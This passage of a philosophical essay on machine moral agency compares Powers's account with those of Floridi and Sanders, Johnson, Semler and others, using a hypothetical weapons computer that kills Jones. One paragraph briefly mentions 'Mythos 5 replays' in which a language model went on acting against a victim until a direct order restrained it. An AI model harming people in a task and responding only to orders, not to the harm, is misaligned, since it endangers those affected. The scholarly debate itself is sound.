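Anderson then tells nearly the same story about his neighbor Sally. A kidnapper takes her to another planet, where her senses malfunction and she believes she is at home growing flowers. She is really mining C2, and the kidnapper has put two translators in her brain. It would be absurd, and rather horrible, to say that she wants to mine C2. Anderson thinks we can be sure of this because Sally is a moral patient, and it matters to her what her words mean. He concludes that only moral patients can have beliefs. This would rule out the kind of computer Powers considers most likely, one that acts from its own reasons but is not owed moral concern.

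Anderson's cases show that it can be unclear where a machine ends and its equipment begins, and that the content of its states may depend on the answer. They are less convincing about moral patients. Sally's capacity to suffer explains why the deception wrongs her, but not why her desire is about flowers rather than something that merely looks like them. Her desire seems to be about real flowers because she remembers them and, if she learned the truth, would say that she had been mistaken all along. This is close to Haugeland's requirement that a thinker grasp the difference between truth and error. If a robot discovered the translators, marked its old reports as false and went looking for C1 again, we would have some reason to say that it had wanted C1, without first deciding whether it could suffer.

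### The child

At the end of his paper, Powers returns to the puzzle of how a programmed machine could produce internal intentional states, and he compares the machine to a child. Parents give a child its DNA, a kind of blueprint for its development, and one could also represent the lessons of its upbringing as instructions from outside. Yet children come to have intentional states of their own and to act for moral reasons. Powers expects future computers to have many of the same abilities, and he expects their learning and experience to influence their behavior. They will never be independent of their blueprint, but he suspects that it will not entirely determine them.

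The analogy does refute one version of the objection. If outside influence were enough to make a reason someone else's, no human being would have reasons of her own. A woman who keeps her promises because her father taught her to is still acting on her own reason. So a critic has to show more than that a computer's states came from its programmers.

But the analogy does not show that a computer could make the same transition. Powers rightly says there is "overwhelming evidence" that children come to act for moral reasons, but we lack such evidence for computers. The comparison with DNA is also weak, because a gene does not express the parents' opinions, whereas a programmer who writes "Jones is to be killed" supplies a complete thought. Upbringing is a better parallel, though children do more than store what their parents tell them. They ask why, try out exceptions and eventually reject some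 of it. If this is how a lesson becomes the child's own, a computer would need to do something similar, and Powers's sketch does not require this.

Whether a computer's reasons are its own depends on what "own" means, as Gudmunsen's thesis shows. Gudmunsen is willing to say that artificial systems have real beliefs and desires, but argues that designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. Some special kinds of design might avoid the problem, and Gudmunsen thinks the most promising is to let artificial agents evolve. On this view, a robot could have a desire that was really about something, and really its own in Powers's sense, but still not be responsible for it, because its designers had determined what it would want.

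Language models are closer to the child than a tax program is, because they learn most of what they can do from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In the Mythos 5 replays, a direct order restrained the model when facts about its victim had not, which gives a small glimpse of how far the likeness goes. Similarly, a child who stops hitting her brother when her mother forbids it, but not when she hears that it hurts him, has learned to obey but has not yet made his pain one of her own reasons.

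## How Floridi and Sanders, Johnson and later writers judge the same computer

Powers considers the computer that kills Jones a moral agent if its own belief, goal and intention caused it to fire. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders define moral agency in a way that doesn't require knowing whether the computer has such states.

### Agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders start from the way people choose to describe a thing. Suppose an electrician examines the computer and records voltages, while a detective records what its camera picked up, when it fired and how its behavior changed over the past month. Each has selected some observable features and ignored the rest. Floridi and Sanders call such a selection a level of abstraction, and they hold that something is or is not an agent only at a given level. At a level that records nothing but deaths and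 what brought them about, a murderer and an earthquake look the same, so a useful level has to include more. They propose three criteria:

- Interactivity: the thing responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

The computer is interactive if it updates its record of Jones's position as he walks. It is autonomous, in this undemanding sense, if it can begin a new search without an outside signal. It is adaptable if it learns from its misses. Powers does not say whether it learns, and a computer with a fixed program could meet his definition without being adaptable. If it learns, Floridi and Sanders would count it as a moral agent because it can act for good or evil, without asking what it believed about Jones.

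The answer can change with the level of abstraction. Someone who reads the code may find one fixed rule for adjusting numbers after each miss, while someone who watches the shooting sees the computer's rules change. The choice of level isn't arbitrary, because some descriptions suit a purpose better than others, and the watcher's description is more useful to someone trying to avoid being shot. But Powers thinks there is a fact about whether the computer acted for a reason, and that it doesn't depend on how anyone describes the computer.

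Floridi and Sanders also define good and evil by what people can observe. They treat morality as a threshold, so an agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For a radiotherapy machine that learns, the threshold could be a maximum dose, which has the advantage that engineers can check it. But the labels "good" and "evil" are crude. A machine that treated ten thousand patients well and overdosed one would be evil. If the threshold were never telling a lie, nearly every person would be evil too.

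In a passage quoted by Behdadi and Munthe (2020) in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Floridi and Sanders say that artificial agents "lack a psychological component", so we do not blame them, but we can still call them sources of evil and respond by censuring or reprogramming them. They think this lets us "stop the regress of looking for the responsible individual". That seems too quick for a case like the Therac-25, where several people had made mistakes that an investigation could find. Behdadi and Munthe also describe the "responsibility gap" that can result, in which the machine did wrong but is not to blame, its makers could not have predicted what it would do, and so nobody answers for the death.

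Powers says he is convinced by the idea of "mind-less morality", but he accepts only part of it. Floridi and Sanders use the phrase to mean that a moral agent needs no mental states. Powers drops only the requirement of consciousness and still requires intentional states. Both sides point out that nobody can look directly into another's mind. Floridi and Sanders conclude that mental states should not be part of the test for moral agency, while Powers keeps them in the definition and says only that we can't insist on inspecting them.

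When the power surge fires the weapon a second early, a detective who records only outward behavior cannot tell that death from a deliberate killing. Floridi and Sanders's approach misses the same difference unless they choose a level of abstraction that includes what happened in the circuits. They would then need a reason to include it, and the obvious reason is Powers's, that the cause of the shot matters.

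*From AI to Octopi and Back* raises a different problem, which is that an octopus's tentacles meet all three criteria but are not agents. If that is right, the criteria do not distinguish an agent from an active part of one, and the weapons computer might be only a part of something larger.

Floridi still separates acting from thinking. According to Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, an announcement of one of his lectures, AI systems act effectively and shape outcomes "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". This extends the 2004 position, although the announcement concerns agency in general and leaves open whether such systems are *moral* agents. If Floridi is right that they have no intentions, Powers would have to say that they are not moral agents.

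### Johnson and the intention to act

Johnson's test is much closer to Powers's, since she took it from their joint manuscript. It has five conditions: an internal state that includes an intending to act, an outward bodily event, a causal link between the two, an effect, and a patient that the effect can harm or help. Powers's definition adds little except that the reason must be the agent's own. Johnson thinks computers meet every condition except the one about internal states. When the computer kills Jones, changes inside it cause the weapon to fire, and the shot harms a moral patient. She grants that computers have intentionality, which their designers put there, but she denies that their states are mental. She adds that even if we could regard them as mental, none would be an intending to act, because that arises from an agent's freedom.

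Johnson illustrates this with John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about Mary. Both believe she is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and see a gun. Only John shoots. For Johnson, the difference is that John freely formed an intending to act.

Powers also requires an intention, but he follows Davidson and the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats intending as a kind of planning, and he does not say where the intention must come from. Johnson, his former co-author, holds that a state counts as an intending to act only if it arises from a freedom that computers do not have. They disagree over this one premise, so she would reject his conclusion even if she accepted everything he says about internal states.

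The premise is hard to defend. We would expect some further difference between John and Jack, perhaps that Jack is more afraid of prison, and a computer could have further states like that too. If there is no other difference, John's choice begins to look like luck, which is a strange basis for holding him responsible. Johnson admits that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious" but thinks morality makes no sense without it. Behdadi and Munthe note that she seems to assume a libertarian view of free will, on which earlier causes do not determine a free choice. Many philosophers reject that view for human beings as well.

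Johnson considers the reply that some computers, such as neural networks, are not fully deterministic either. She answers that we cannot know whether they are undetermined in the way that matters morally. This may be true, but it supports only doubt, not her conclusion that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents.

Johnson also argues from design. Suppose a child steps on a landmine years after a war and dies. The mine acted without anyone's help, but its designer and the soldiers who laid it explain why it was there and why it exploded. Johnson says the same of a program that spreads a worm across the internet and teaches itself better ways to break in, because "it learns as it was programmed to learn". She would say that the designer, the user and the computer killed Jones together, and that people who release a program they cannot predict are putting others at risk.

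Powers can accept nearly all of this. Several agents can share in one killing, so the computer may have had its own reason even if the designer and the user were also involved. Behdadi and Munthe use his comparison with a child to make this point. Johnson also fears that talk of independent computer agents will draw attention away from the people who build and deploy them. This concern applies most strongly to Floridi and Sanders, who welcome an end to the search for a responsible person. It is a good reason to speak carefully, but it is not evidence about what a computer can intend.

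The philosopher John Sullins compares robots to service dogs, which fall between a child and a landmine. People breed and train a service dog for a task, but the dog is more than their tool. According to Balogh (2019), Sullins considers this analogy without fully endorsing it. Balogh rejects it, arguing that a robot, unlike a dog, cannot carry any responsibility within a network of moral agents.

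### Whether a moral agent must be conscious

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote a book on building moral machines, leave it out for practical reasons, holding that designers need only match human behavior. Powers replies that a computer would need intentional states of its own to match that behavior, though he does not explain why a good enough imitation would fail.

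Powers himself argues that having content does not require consciousness, because a book's sentences are about things and yet a book is not conscious. This is true but doesn't help him. A book has only external content, which comes from the people who write and read it, and nobody thinks books act for reasons. Powers needs an example of something unconscious that has *internal* intentional states.

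*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) gives better examples. In one, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country. The belief is hers and helps explain why she packs her passport for Zurich, but having it does not feel like anything. This shows that a particular belief need not be conscious. But Kaitlyn herself is conscious, so the example does not show that something with no experience at all could have beliefs.

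Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, thinks a moral agent must be conscious. He says it must be able to choose freely and to know right from wrong. This knowledge includes grasping basic moral principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant and applying it correctly in clear cases. He finds it reasonable to think that these capacities presuppose consciousness. His main reason is that moral agents are accountable for what they do, and it would be irrational to praise or punish something that could never feel pride or shame.

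This may be correct about some kinds of praise and punishment. Scolding a computer to make it feel bad is pointless if it feels nothing. But people also blame someone to say that he did wrong, to demand an explanation or to warn others. Semler makes a similar distinction. If a nonconscious agent helped a stranger because helping was right, praising the agent to make it happy would be pointless, but it could still deserve the praise.

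Semler imagines a team that wants to build a robot moral agent but cannot make it conscious. She argues that the robot could still have the four capacities that moral agency requires. It could act, because beliefs, desires and intentions need not feel like anything. It could also have moral concepts. Someone who has never felt pain cannot know what pain is like, but could know that people in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is bad. When we think about other people's pain, we already use a concept of pain that does not depend on feeling it ourselves.

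The robot would also have to respond to moral reasons. Semler illustrates the steps involved with Aleks, who can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would hurt nobody. Aleks has to notice that the quick route would injure someone, treat this as a reason against taking it, and be able to change his route for that reason. None of these steps seems to require a feeling, although feelings help people take them.

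Moral understanding is harder. Semler describes it as the ability to explain why an act is wrong and apply that explanation to new cases. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher whom Semler discusses, argues that an agent needs at least some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler points out that a person who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters morally. But such a person has probably known fear and loss and can build on them, while the robot has no such experience. Semler grants that her case is partly speculative because no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness. She concludes, fairly, that the other side now has to explain what a small amount of feeling would add, but this leaves the question open.

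This helps Powers somewhat, but less than the titles of the two papers suggest. Semler's requirements are much stricter than his. She says that toddlers can act but are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts, so she avoids the problem that small children pose for Powers's definition. The computer that kills Jones would also fail her requirements, since nothing in Powers's story suggests that it has the concept of wrongness or could spare Jones because killing him would be wrong. If Semler is right, the computer is still not a moral agent, but its lack of consciousness is not the reason.

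### Agents that are not patients

Powers thinks people may resist calling computers moral agents for fear of owing them something. He replies that computers could be agents without being moral patients, and argues that they are unlikely to qualify as patients under the main moral theories. Utilitarians count beings that can feel as patients. Strict Kantians count free beings with a kind of soul, and present-day deontologists count rational, autonomous beings. Aristotelians count humans, who have a natural purpose, while some environmental ethicists include species and ecosystems.

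This survey is weakest on present-day deontologists. Powers built Kant's practical reason into his account of agency, and a computer that had it would have a fair claim to be rational and autonomous, which would make it a moral patient on their theory. A utilitarian could much more easily accept that a computer is an agent but is owed nothing because it feels nothing.

Powers argues that Floridi and Sanders were too quick to dismiss agents that are not moral patients as unrealistic. They thought such an agent would have to be supernatural, like Aristotle's God, who affects the world but cannot be affected by it. Powers has the stronger argument. Anyone can affect a computer by unplugging it, but being easy to damage does not make something a moral patient.

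He briefly considers whether likeness to human beings could determine who is a moral patient. A computer that grieved at the right moment, felt guilt when it should and worried about other people's happiness might deserve some respect. But he distrusts this test because people have used unlikeness to a "standard" patient as a pretext to discriminate against women and minorities and to disregard intelligent apes.

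This history is a good reason for caution, but it should also make him less confident, because in each of his examples people wrongly denied that someone mattered. He makes a similar denial when he says that, without knowing more about whether computers can feel pain or possess dignity, he is unconvinced that we must acknowledge their moral worth. Yet when he asked whether a computer's states could be meaningful to it, he counted the lack of contrary evidence in the computer's favor. He needs a reason for treating missing evidence so differently in the two cases, particularly since a mistake about moral patients could mean harming something that matters.

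### Whether to drop the question

Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should stop asking what makes a machine a moral agent. In their view, writers in this debate use so many concepts of moral agency that they often do not really disagree, and the debate gives little guidance to anyone deciding what to do with a machine. They would instead ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible. After Jones's death, for example, people would have to decide who compensates his family, whether to retrain or scrap the computer, and whether its operator may defend himself by saying the computer made the decision.

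These decisions depend on ethics and on consequences, including the value of the machine's work and the harm it could do. Behdadi and Munthe suggest that very advanced machines might be like growing children, whom we gradually hold responsible for more. They also describe what they call the demarcation problem. A rule that excluded every machine from these practices might also exclude some human beings who belong in them, and a rule that included every human being who belongs might also admit machines that do not.

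Powers could answer that people often need to know why the machine acted before they can choose the right response. If a surge fired the weapon, engineers should fix the wiring. If the computer fired because it had the goal of killing Jones, better wiring would leave that goal in place. And if the computer could weigh reasons, it might be worth asking it to explain itself and telling it why it was wrong, which would be useless with a landmine.

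Behdadi and Munthe could accept this without accepting the rest of Powers's account. To choose between new wiring, a new goal and an argument, people need to know what caused the shot and what would change the computer's behavior next time, but not whether the goal meant anything to the computer.
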